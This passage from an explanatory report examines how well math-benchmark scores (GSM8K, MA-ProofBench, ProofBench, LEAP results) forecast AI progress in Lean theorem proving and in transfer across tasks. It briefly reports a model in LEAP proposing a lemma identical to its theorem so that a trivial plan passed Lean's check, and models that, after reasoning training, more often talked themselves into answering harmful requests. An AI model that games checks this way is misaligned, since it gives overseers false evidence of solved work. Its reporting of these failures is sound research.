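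Results on two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, suggest that leaked answers were not the main cause. Newer models had no significant advantage when researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. When the models saw the same questions with the options listed and had to choose one, newer models were 11 to 12 points ahead. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats.

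On GSM8K, however, familiarity with the questions is hard to separate from mathematical skill. Training an older model on 600,000 problems may teach it some mathematics as well as the usual form of the questions. The experiment therefore shows that training on word problems can produce the newer models' advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage is superficial.

Either way, a forecaster who fits one GSM8K curve to both groups could mistake the 19-point gap for a gain in general capability. Training every model on the same practice problems before testing avoids this mistake. The gap between these models is now of historical interest, since developers routinely train on mathematics problems.

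### Scores close to the maximum

GSM8K contains mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites a question that begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 questions with wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous ones in a set of 1,000 test questions. It checked only those on which OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the reference answer, so it could have missed others. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed.

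A capable model can lose marks on a faulty question even when its answer is reasonable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a question whose reference answer depends on an unnatural reading of "twice the cost". Of 134 models, 107 chose the more natural reading, including every leading reasoning model. If about 2 percent of the questions are faulty, a perfect solver would score roughly 98 or 99 percent. A higher score could indicate memorised answers.

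Chance error matters more near the top of the scale as well. For a model that scores 97 percent on 1,319 questions, the 95 percent interval is

0.97 ± 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,319)

or about 96.1 to 97.9 percent. The table applies the p^n relation to a task with ten times as many equally reliable steps. It also shows what happens if 2 percent of the questions are faulty and the model loses the mark on all of them.

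| | Success on GSM8K-length problems | Success with ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 97.0% (96.1 to 97.9) | 74% (67 to 81) |
| Without the faulty questions | 99.0% (98.0 to 99.9) | 90% (82 to 99) |

The faulty questions shift the forecast by 16 points, more than twice the chance error of about 7. A test with 18,000 questions would narrow the first forecast to between 72 and 76 percent, but it wouldn't reduce the shift if the same share of its answers were wrong.

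A nearly saturated test can obscure large differences between models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 95.2 and 94.2 percent on the full GSM8K test, but their scores differed by almost 16 points on Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems with two extra clauses.

Longer problems can also expose weaknesses that GSM8K's short ones do not. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on generated problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. GPT-4o solved 29 of 30 problems that needed two operations, but only 15 of 30 that needed eleven. Always answering zero would have been right about 30 percent of the time.

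For a strong model, a forecaster would therefore learn more from longer or chained word problems than from another run of GSM8K. The forecaster could measure directly how quickly success falls with length, instead of estimating it by raising an uncertain score to the tenth power.

### Which gains should carry over

Three hypothetical models each improve from 80 to 90 percent on GSM8K, but for different reasons. A second task has ten times as many steps of the same kind and a different answer format. None of the models has trouble with the new format.

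| Reason for the GSM8K gain | New task before | New task after |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors per step | 11% | 35% |
| Grader no longer rejects correct answers for their format | 35% | 35% |
| Memorised answers to half the questions | 11% | 11% |

Only the model that makes fewer errors improves on the new task. The model that learned the answer format could already solve more problems than its old score suggested, so its new score gives a more accurate forecast even though its ability hasn't changed. Memorisation makes the forecast too high.

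Real training can produce more than one of these gains. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma2-27B on solutions to GSM8K's training problems, its scores on both single and paired questions rose over the first 100 training steps. By step 400, its GSM8K score had risen further but its score on pairs had fallen, so only the early gains carried over to longer problems. Similarly, when Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on problems with one extra clause, it got slightly better at those but worse at problems with two extra clauses.

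Models can do better when their training problems are more varied. Ye and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on synthetic problems that took at most 15 operations and had too many possible solution patterns for the model to have memorised them all. It solved 99 percent of new problems of the same kind and could also solve problems with 20 or more operations. The arithmetic in the problems was deliberately easy, so the model must have learned to work out which quantities to calculate and in what order.

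A lower error rate also helps only if it is on the kinds of steps that the target task requires. A model that gets better at tracking quantities might also get better at tracking the assumptions in a proof. More reliable multiplication would help much less in Lean, where a single command can do routine algebra.

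## From solving a problem to proving it in Lean

A model that has worked out why a theorem is true still has to write the argument as code that Lean accepts. In mid-2026, models that could write a sound prose proof of most theorems on a test still failed at this step. By the autumn, the best models were proving every theorem on a graduate-level benchmark in Lean. The improvement came partly from better models and partly from better ways of using them.

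### What Lean demands beyond the mathematics

Every expression in Lean has a type, such as whole number, real number or function, and both sides of an equation must have the same type. Mathlib has a separate type for the size of a set, distinct from the real numbers, because a size can be infinite. Pu and colleagues describe a small model specialised in Lean that confused the two types. The theorem concerned signed measures, which give each region an amount that can be positive or negative, like electric charge. The model set the total charge in a region, ignoring sign, equal to the absolute value of the net charge. Lean rejected the equation because the two sides had different types.

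The equation is also false, because a region with one positive and one negative unit of charge has a net charge of 0 but a total of 2. Pu and colleagues classify this failure as a type error, so their categories are based on the error the checker reported, which isn't always the mathematical mistake.

Lean also requires the exact name of every library result. In a proof about harmonic functions, a much larger prover wrote `InnerProductSpace.HarmonicOn` instead of Mathlib's `InnerProductSpace.HarmonicOnNhd`, an error a human reader would hardly have noticed.

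A proof written in prose can contain gaps that Lean would reject. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof by ChatGPT that wrongly assumed a certain function never gives the same output for two different inputs. The mathematicians discovered the error only after Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, had finished a complete Lean proof. When they translated the code back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty function with one that worked, which took mathematical skill as well as knowledge of Lean.

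The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that a Lean statement can compile even if it omits a hypothesis or makes an empty claim. For example, one exam question in MA-ProofBench asks for a proof that a certain kind of set always contains a point nearest to any given point. The question leaves implicit that the set isn't empty, but the Lean version has to include this condition, or the theorem would be false. To catch such errors, Pu and colleagues had three experts translate each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and accepted the statement only if at least two approved it.

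A theorem is sometimes easier to prove in Lean because Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, already contains a more general one. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved a doctoral-level result about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces by finding such a theorem and adapting its conclusion in a few lines. Mathlib contains little in some other areas. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems but had to leave 23 without a Lean version because Mathlib lacked the necessary material. A theorem's difficulty on paper is therefore only a rough guide to its difficulty in Lean, and the difficulty in Lean changes as people extend the library.

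### Good proofs in prose, almost none in Lean

MA-ProofBench, from June 2026, gives the clearest comparison of the two skills. Its 200 theorems come from mathematical analysis, the study of limits, integrals and infinite processes. Half are undergraduate textbook exercises, and half come from doctoral qualifying exams.

Three open models attempted the same theorems in prose and in Lean. Each model wrote one prose proof per theorem, which GPT-5.5 graded, and only full marks counted as a success. In Lean, each model had 32 attempts per theorem and needed only one to succeed.

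| Model | Undergraduate, prose | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, prose | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

Each column is out of 100 theorems. GLM-5.1's reported success rates imply that only two of its 3,200 attempts at the undergraduate theorems succeeded, both on the same theorem.

GPT-5.5 may have given full marks to some flawed proofs, but that can't explain a gap this large. If half of the undergraduate-level prose proofs it passed for GLM-5.1 were wrong, GLM-5.1 would still have 45 correct proofs at that level, against one in Lean. Lean also had the advantage of more attempts.

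The top two models rank in opposite order in prose and in Lean. GLM-5.1 wrote 165 correct prose proofs across both levels and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 151, but in Lean they proved 1 and 9 theorems. If the results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a prose gap that large about 9 percent of the time and a Lean gap that large about 2 percent of the time. GLM-5.1's lead in prose is therefore less certain than DeepSeek-V3.2's lead in Lean, and the safer conclusion is that two models of similar strength in prose differed clearly in Lean. Conversely, GLM-5.1 wrote 57 more correct prose proofs than Qwen3-235B but proved no more theorems in Lean.

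Pu and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that on most problems the models first worked out an informal proof and then translated it into Lean. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-235B apparently went wrong in the translation. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have done better simply because its training gave it a better command of Mathlib, but its results alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

Stronger models did better but still proved few of the theorems. With eight attempts, GPT-5.5 proved 16 percent of the undergraduate theorems and 5 percent of the doctoral ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 13 and 5 percent. The best specialised prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, proved 6.9 and 0.4 percent. It beat every open general model on the undergraduate theorems, but with 32 attempts it proved one doctoral theorem, while DeepSeek-V3.2 proved two.

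Pu and colleagues sorted a sample of failed attempts into four types:

- Made-up or misused library names. The model invents a plausible name, or leaves out the prefix that tells Lean where to look.
- Type errors, like the one about electric charge.
- Incomplete proofs. The model writes "sorry" in place of a hard step, or uses an automatic command that can't do the job.
- Syntax errors. One of DeepSeek-V3.2's failed proofs used λ as a variable, as a textbook might, but Lean reserves that symbol for defining functions.

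The first and third types were the most common. Together they accounted for 82 of the sampled DeepSeek-V3.2 failures at the undergraduate level and 62 at the doctoral level. DeepSeek-V3.2 also made 37 syntax errors at the doctoral level. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 of the doctoral failures were incomplete proofs, which suggests that it had fewer problems with names and syntax but could not complete the argument itself.

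An incomplete Lean proof may reflect weak mathematics, weak Lean skills or both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to show that a certain function of two variables equals (x + y) times a continuous function. It defined the right function, including its value where x + y = 0, but wrote the placeholder "sorry" instead of proving it continuous there. A lenient grader might have accepted a prose proof that covered that step in one sentence.

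All of these models worked under conditions that would keep most mathematicians from getting far in Lean. They had to write the whole proof at once, without searching Mathlib or seeing Lean's error messages, and their output could not exceed about 32,000 tokens.

### Specialised provers and general models

Yuan and colleagues separately tested the skills that go into a proof. Besides the Lean theorems, MathAdv has 81 final-answer questions and 293 multiple-choice questions, most of which ask which theorem or idea would help. One Lean problem, for instance, is about how long a random walk takes to reach either of two boundaries. The matching final-answer question asks for the average time, and the multiple-choice question asks which of five results is most useful.

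| Model | Type | Lean proofs | Final answers | Choosing the useful idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised | 21.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with tree search | Specialised | 16.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Specialised | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |

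GPT-5.4 got 13 times as many final answers right as Goedel-Prover-SFT, but the two models proved the same share of theorems. Among the four models with both scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the most final answers right and proved the fewest theorems.

The comparison put the general models at some disadvantage. Goedel-Prover-V2 could revise its proofs after its first 32 attempts, and the older DeepSeek prover searched through many partial proofs, while GPT-5.4 made 32 separate attempts. Yuan and colleagues also capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens where the system allowed it, which probably hurts a model that reasons at length. In a separate test with a fixed budget, GPT-5.4 proved 9.1 percent of the theorems without Lean's error messages and 13.8 percent with them. The messages mostly helped it fix local mistakes and seldom helped when the proof's strategy was wrong.

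Yuan and colleagues added the useful idea from the multiple-choice question to the prompt for the Lean proof. This hint helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 but substantially lowered the scores of two Goedel provers. The provers had learned from formal proofs, and advice in ordinary language may have made them less likely to use patterns that worked.

Specialised provers could also be sensitive to wording. Experts rewrote 30 problems so that they looked different but needed the same mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six of the originals but not their rewritten versions, and the reverse never happened. Its success rate also varied by subject, from 70 percent in number theory to zero in topology. Changing the mix of subjects on a Lean benchmark could therefore considerably raise or lower the same model's score.

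Knowing which earlier results to build on is also a separate skill. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) gave small provers 64 attempts at classical theorems, with and without the supporting results as extra assumptions. Without them, three of the provers each proved 5.3 percent of the theorems. With them, one rose to 26.3 percent, another to 12.3 percent and the third to only 7.0 percent. A fourth prover proved 3.5 percent either way.

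By September 2026, general models had overtaken small specialised provers at proving individual steps of a solution. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) splits the solutions to 3,015 analysis exercises into 26,116 steps and turns each step into a small Lean theorem. A model attempting a step can assume everything the earlier steps established. The table gives single-attempt results on a sample of 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from. The middle column is calculated by raising the success rate per step to the seventh power, since the median exercise has seven steps.

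| Model | Steps proved | Expected for seven steps | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3% | 20% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 17% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7% | 9% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.5% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 29.7% | 0.02% | 4.0% |

The strongest models did worse on whole exercises than the calculation predicts. A model proving an exercise has to choose the steps as well as carry them out, and Xie and colleagues' limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may have cut some long proofs short. The weakest model did much better than predicted, probably because some exercises are short or consist mostly of easy steps.

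Even success on individual Lean steps did not reliably predict success on whole Lean proofs. With eight attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.9 percent of the steps, but they proved 21.4 and 13.9 percent of the exercises, respectively. DeepSeek V4 Pro far outscored the small Goedel prover on steps but proved fewer whole exercises. Scores on word problems should therefore predict success on proofs much less reliably than scores on steps do.

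### One model, several ways of using it

LEAP is a system that Kung and colleagues built around a general model, with no special training in Lean. It works much as mathematicians do on a large formal project, by writing a plan and proving it piece by piece. Given a theorem, it goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a proof in prose, translates it into Lean, and revises the code in response to error messages. It can also search Mathlib.
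2. If this fails, the model writes a plan that reduces the theorem to several smaller results, or lemmas. It then writes a Lean proof that assumes those lemmas, and Lean checks that the theorem really follows from them.
3. The model reviews the plan and rejects it if the lemmas are irrelevant or no easier than the theorem.
4. LEAP treats each remaining lemma as a new theorem and starts again from step 1. If a plan leads nowhere, it goes back and tries another.
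5. LEAP stores every lemma in a shared record, so a lemma that it proves for one plan can serve in another.

Splitting a proof into lemmas that Lean checks separately can make a model much more likely to succeed. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and a model gets each one right in 30 percent of attempts. If the model has to write the whole proof at once, it succeeds about 6 times in a million, and 200 attempts give it roughly a 0.1 percent chance. Now suppose that Lean checks each lemma separately and the model has 20 attempts at each. That is still 200 attempts, but each one is much shorter. The model's chance of proving any given lemma is 1 − 0.7^20, or 99.9 percent, and its chance of proving all ten is about 99 percent. The example assumes that attempts are independent and that the model already has a good plan, so the real gain will usually be smaller. The important difference from a word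 problem is that Lean can confirm each part before the model goes on.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half in a basic set and half in an advanced one. The table shows how the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, performed in different set-ups.

| Set-up | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
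| 128 separate attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| 128 separate attempts, given a correct prose proof | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt with up to 20 revisions | 36.6% | Not reported |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, another system, two runs | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| LEAP without the shared record of lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP, two runs | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The difference was even greater on the 2025 Putnam, a math competition for North American undergraduates. On its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved none of the 12 problems in 128 attempts at each, but inside LEAP it proved all 12.

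These comparisons don't hold computation equal, since one run of LEAP can involve many calls to the model. It used about 28 million tokens on the Putnam problems. However, extra computation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a single attempt with at most 20 revisions beat 128 separate attempts on the basic set. Using Lean's error messages was more effective than starting over. But Goedel-Prover-V2's score fell from 10.0 to 6.6 percent with the same treatment. Reading an error message and changing one's approach may depend on broad skills that a specialised prover lacks.

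Reviewing the plans also mattered, at least on the hardest case. Without this review, LEAP failed to solve one Putnam problem in eight runs. In one of these runs, it proposed a lemma identical to the theorem it was trying to prove, and Lean accepted the plan because the theorem follows trivially from that lemma.

Kung and colleagues argue that writing valid Lean was the main obstacle, because the model could already solve these problems in prose. But the prose scores they cite, 55.2 percent on the basic set and 17.6 percent on the advanced one, are from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they don't show what Gemini 3.1 Pro could do. The second row of the table is better evidence. When given a correct prose proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved no more of the problems in 128 attempts than without one, although its average success rate on the advanced set rose from 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

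Across both sets, LEAP proved every problem in algebra and number theory but only 2 of the 14 in geometry. Results also depended on the model. Numina-Lean-Agent reached 76.7 and 43.3 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model, far above its results with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

### Theorem proving in late 2026

Several Lean benchmarks are now saturated. On miniF2F, whose problems range from high-school to olympiad level, Mistral's free model Leanstral 1.5 scores 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*. It also proved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on decades of the Putnam competition. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports 99.4 percent on PutnamBench for the company's own system, Aleph Prover. Leanstral scored 87 percent on a benchmark of master's-level algebra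 but only 34 percent on a doctoral-level one.

General models have improved just as dramatically. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) has a private test of 100 theorems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, which human experts translated into Lean. Models can search Mathlib and run code for up to 40 turns before they submit a proof. These are some of the results as of 29 October 2026:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
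|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5: 77% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 100% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 26% | Gemini 4 Argon: 99% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 83% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 99% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4: 16% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, so Google's models went from proving about a quarter of the theorems to nearly all of them within the year. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 100 percent. Proofs have also become cheap and quick to produce, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaging 56 cents and under six minutes per theorem.

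Low scores on ProofBench don't always indicate weak mathematics. Nearly every proof DeepSeek V4 submitted was correct, but it usually ran out of turns without submitting anything. Vals AI gives every model a turn counter and repeated warnings, but finds that many still fail to finish reliably. A curve fitted to these scores would partly predict whether models submit a proof before their turns run out.

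Lean's public leaderboard is a harder test. It collects difficult theorems that people can state with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra set-up, preferably with a known proof in prose. ByteDance's Seed Prover was first in one version of the leaderboard, with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Prover was first in another, with 264. These counts overstate how fast the systems improved, because the collection has also grown from the 60 problems it had when Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph Prover had solved 31.

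AI systems have also proved results that were new to mathematicians. Many of the early ones answered questions posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century Hungarian mathematician. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that AI had solved four of these problems without human help. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how, in January, GPT-5.2 Pro gave an informal argument for another and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. A mathematician then used ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into a readable proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus later solved nine Erdős problems, and LEAP proved the same nine from their Lean statements, without seeing the earlier proofs. LEAP's perfect score is less surprising given that a similar system had already solved all nine.

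Proofs at this level can be very long. The system described in *LeanMarathon* translated seven theorems from two research papers into Lean, including the answer to one of the four problems from December. This took about 27,000 lines of code, organised into 302 lemmas and theorems. A model would have almost no chance of writing such a proof in one attempt.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a broad set of new results on open problems from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, roughly as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs and said it would add more as it obtained them. The other results had prose proofs but no Lean proofs yet, so even at the frontier, writing a proof and formalizing it in Lean were still partly separate steps.

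### What a word-problem curve could have predicted

People who believe in a single general capability can cite these results as support. Three of the four systems that share first place on ProofBench are general-purpose Claude models, and the fourth, Aleph Prover, specialises in formal mathematics. LEAP's underlying model had no special training as a prover, and the general models that Xie and colleagues tested beat every specialised prover on single steps. Someone who predicted in 2021 that models good enough at ordinary reasoning would eventually prove theorems in Lean would have been right.

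It is harder to tell how much of this success came from general skill. Developers rarely disclose how many Lean proofs they train on, and the leading developers may have added many. Mistral developed Leanstral specifically for Lean, with further training at several stages. Proponents of the contingent view could therefore argue that models improved at formal proof because developers worked on it. Lean training and general capability have increased together, so separating their effects requires controlled training experiments rather than comparisons of finished models.

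Either way, a curve for word problems would not have predicted when the progress on Lean would come. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K in 2023, which left little room for improvement on that benchmark before most of the progress on Lean took place. MA-ProofBench shows that harder informal mathematics was also an unreliable predictor. In June 2026, GLM-5.1's prose proofs suggested that it had largely mastered undergraduate analysis, but its Lean score was 1 percent.

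The curve also would not have shown how to get the proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro proves none of the 12 Putnam problems without LEAP and all of them with it. Its ability at word problems is the same in both cases, so its word-problem score alone could not predict both results.

On the single scale for models and benchmarks, using LEAP leaves the model's capability unchanged but lowers the benchmark's difficulty. If the advanced set has a slope of 3, like the invented Lean benchmark earlier, the rise from 3.3 to 56.7 percent corresponds to a drop in difficulty of about 1.2 units. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so LEAP raised this score about as much as two years of progress in the models would have. The real slope is unknown, and a steeper one would make the effect smaller. But a forecaster who had predicted the models' capability perfectly could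 still have been off by a year or more in predicting their proof scores.

Scores on single Lean steps would have given an earlier signal of progress than scores on whole theorems. In Xie and colleagues' full set, three small provers proved between 32 and 35 percent of the steps but only 3 to 4 percent of the exercises. They also proved at least one step in more than 70 percent of the exercises they failed. To predict from step scores when provers would succeed on whole theorems, a forecaster would also have had to anticipate systems like LEAP, which find the steps and combine them.

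## Whether training on one kind of problem improves another

Benchmark scores correlate in much the same way whether training on one task improves performance on another or developers train models on each task separately. A controlled training experiment can distinguish these explanations. If researchers train a copy of a model on word problems and the copy then proves more theorems than the original, the extra training caused the gain, because nothing else differs between the two.

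The gain may still have little to do with mathematics, because almost any training on questions also teaches a model how to present its answers. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested a pretrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 MATH problems. It scored 13.6 percent when the grader accepted only answers in the requested format and 56.5 percent when the grader accepted answers found anywhere in the response. Training that taught this model only the format could therefore raise its score under the stricter grading by more than 40 points.

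### An audit of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that did well on mathematics after extra training in reasoning. They used four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams) and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

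Their Transferability Index compares a model's gains in one of the other groups with its gains in mathematics. The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the score before training. The index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that scores outside mathematics rose on average, and a negative one means that they fell.

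The results differed mainly by training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example solutions, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. Huan and colleagues list results for nine fine-tuned models and six reinforcement-learning models. All nine fine-tuned models got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models got better. However, eight of the nine fine-tuned models also improved on other reasoning tasks.

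These models differed in their starting points as well as their training method. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they had more of that ability to lose. All six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, which had more room to improve at following instructions.

### One set of problems, two training methods

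To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained copies of a single base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Another imitated solutions by Qwen3-32B, a larger model, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong answers. The table gives scores in percent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
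|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
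| HeadQA | Medical exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented content | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score. Fine-tuning raised the average mathematics score almost as much, but it lowered scores on OlympiadBench, programming, medical exams and all four tasks that need little reasoning.

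The reinforcement-learning copy's relative gains averaged 176 percent in mathematics (328, 309, 45 and 21 percent) and 52 percent on the last four benchmarks (182, 9, 1 and 14 percent). The index is therefore 100 × 52/176, or about 29.

Most of that 29 comes from CoQA, where the starting score was so low that an 18-point gain counts as 182 percent. Without CoQA, the index falls to about 5. The index can also become very large when a model barely improves at mathematics. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, mostly because its average mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3 percent.

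Answer format probably accounts for some of the largest changes. The base model's 10.7 percent on ACPBench is lower than guessing would score on multiple-choice questions, so its score may understate its planning ability. The fine-tuned copy's 2.3 percent on HaluEval is also far below chance, and that copy may have stopped answering in the expected form. Reinforcement learning still improved the three reasoning scores other than ACPBench by an average of 26 percent, while fine-tuning left them about the same.

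### Why reinforcement learning might preserve other skills

Huan and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. Training a model on its own attempts mostly strengthens some of its existing habits, while training it to imitate another model makes it adopt that model's habits, including irrelevant ones.

To check this, they had each trained model write a response and looked at how highly the base model would have ranked each token. For a resignation email, 14 tokens had changed rank in the reinforcement-learning model's response and 158 in the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model now worked through the email as if it were a mathematics problem, often using "wait" and "alternatively". The models' internal activity also shifted less after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

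This explains the fine-tuned model's decline better than the other model's improvement. A model that barely changes should keep its old skills, but that alone would not make it better at programming.

Other studies from 2025 found less transfer. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics again preserved a more balanced set of skills than fine-tuning did, but it produced limited gains outside mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports steady improvement on mathematics of every difficulty, from GSM8K to AIME, but only marginal gains in programming and science. Larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Training on one kind of short-answer mathematics problem thus seems to help more reliably with other kinds than with other subjects.

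### Longer training changes the result for fine-tuning

Ren, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) challenged the conclusion that fine-tuning transfers poorly in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, scores on programming, science and following instructions typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting level.

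Huan and colleagues had stopped training after one and a half passes through the data, so they may have measured the model near its low point. Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps and examples per step, eight passes through 2,500 problems led to a GPQA Diamond score of 59.9 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for one pass through 20,000.

Ren and colleagues also varied the problems and solutions. One version kept the same problems but removed the long reasoning, leaving only a short worked solution. Another replaced the problems with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by simple arithmetic to reach a target.

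| Benchmark | Before | Mathematics, long reasoning | Mathematics, short solutions | Countdown, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 43.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 61.3% |

Training on long solutions to an arithmetic game improved the model's performance on competition mathematics far more than training on short solutions to real mathematics problems did. The game can't have taught the model the number theory or geometry that AIME requires. Ren and colleagues think the model learned how to work through a problem, for example by checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

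This is some of the best evidence that practice at simple arithmetic can improve much harder mathematics, but the effect depends on the model. The same Countdown data raised the MATH-500 score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model, by less than one point. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without learning to use it well. After training on long solutions, models also more often produced reasoning that led them to answer harmful requests.

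### When reinforcement learning helps and when it hurts

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the other half of Huan and colleagues' conclusion, that reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over broadly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on Huan and colleagues' problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but not at every task.

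Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model. Still, even with identical training problems, a gain in mathematics did not reliably predict whether performance on other tasks would improve or decline.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. Their mathematical model assumes that training favours a certain set of strategies on a new task, and that the model keeps its old preferences among them. If the model also carries out every valid strategy correctly, its success rate after long training is

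P = (old probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) / (old probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose that on a new task a model uses strategy A 20 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 30 percent, and that only A and C work. Before training, it succeeds half the time. The effect of training then depends on which strategies it favours:

| Strategies that training favours | Success on the new task |
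|---|---|
| A and C | 100% |
| A and B | 29% |
| B only | 0% |

The same amount of progress in mathematics can therefore help or hurt on another task. Real responses partly fit this picture. Across 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. But about 13 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model may have used those strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts, or the model may have learned them during training.

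### Which mathematical training data help most

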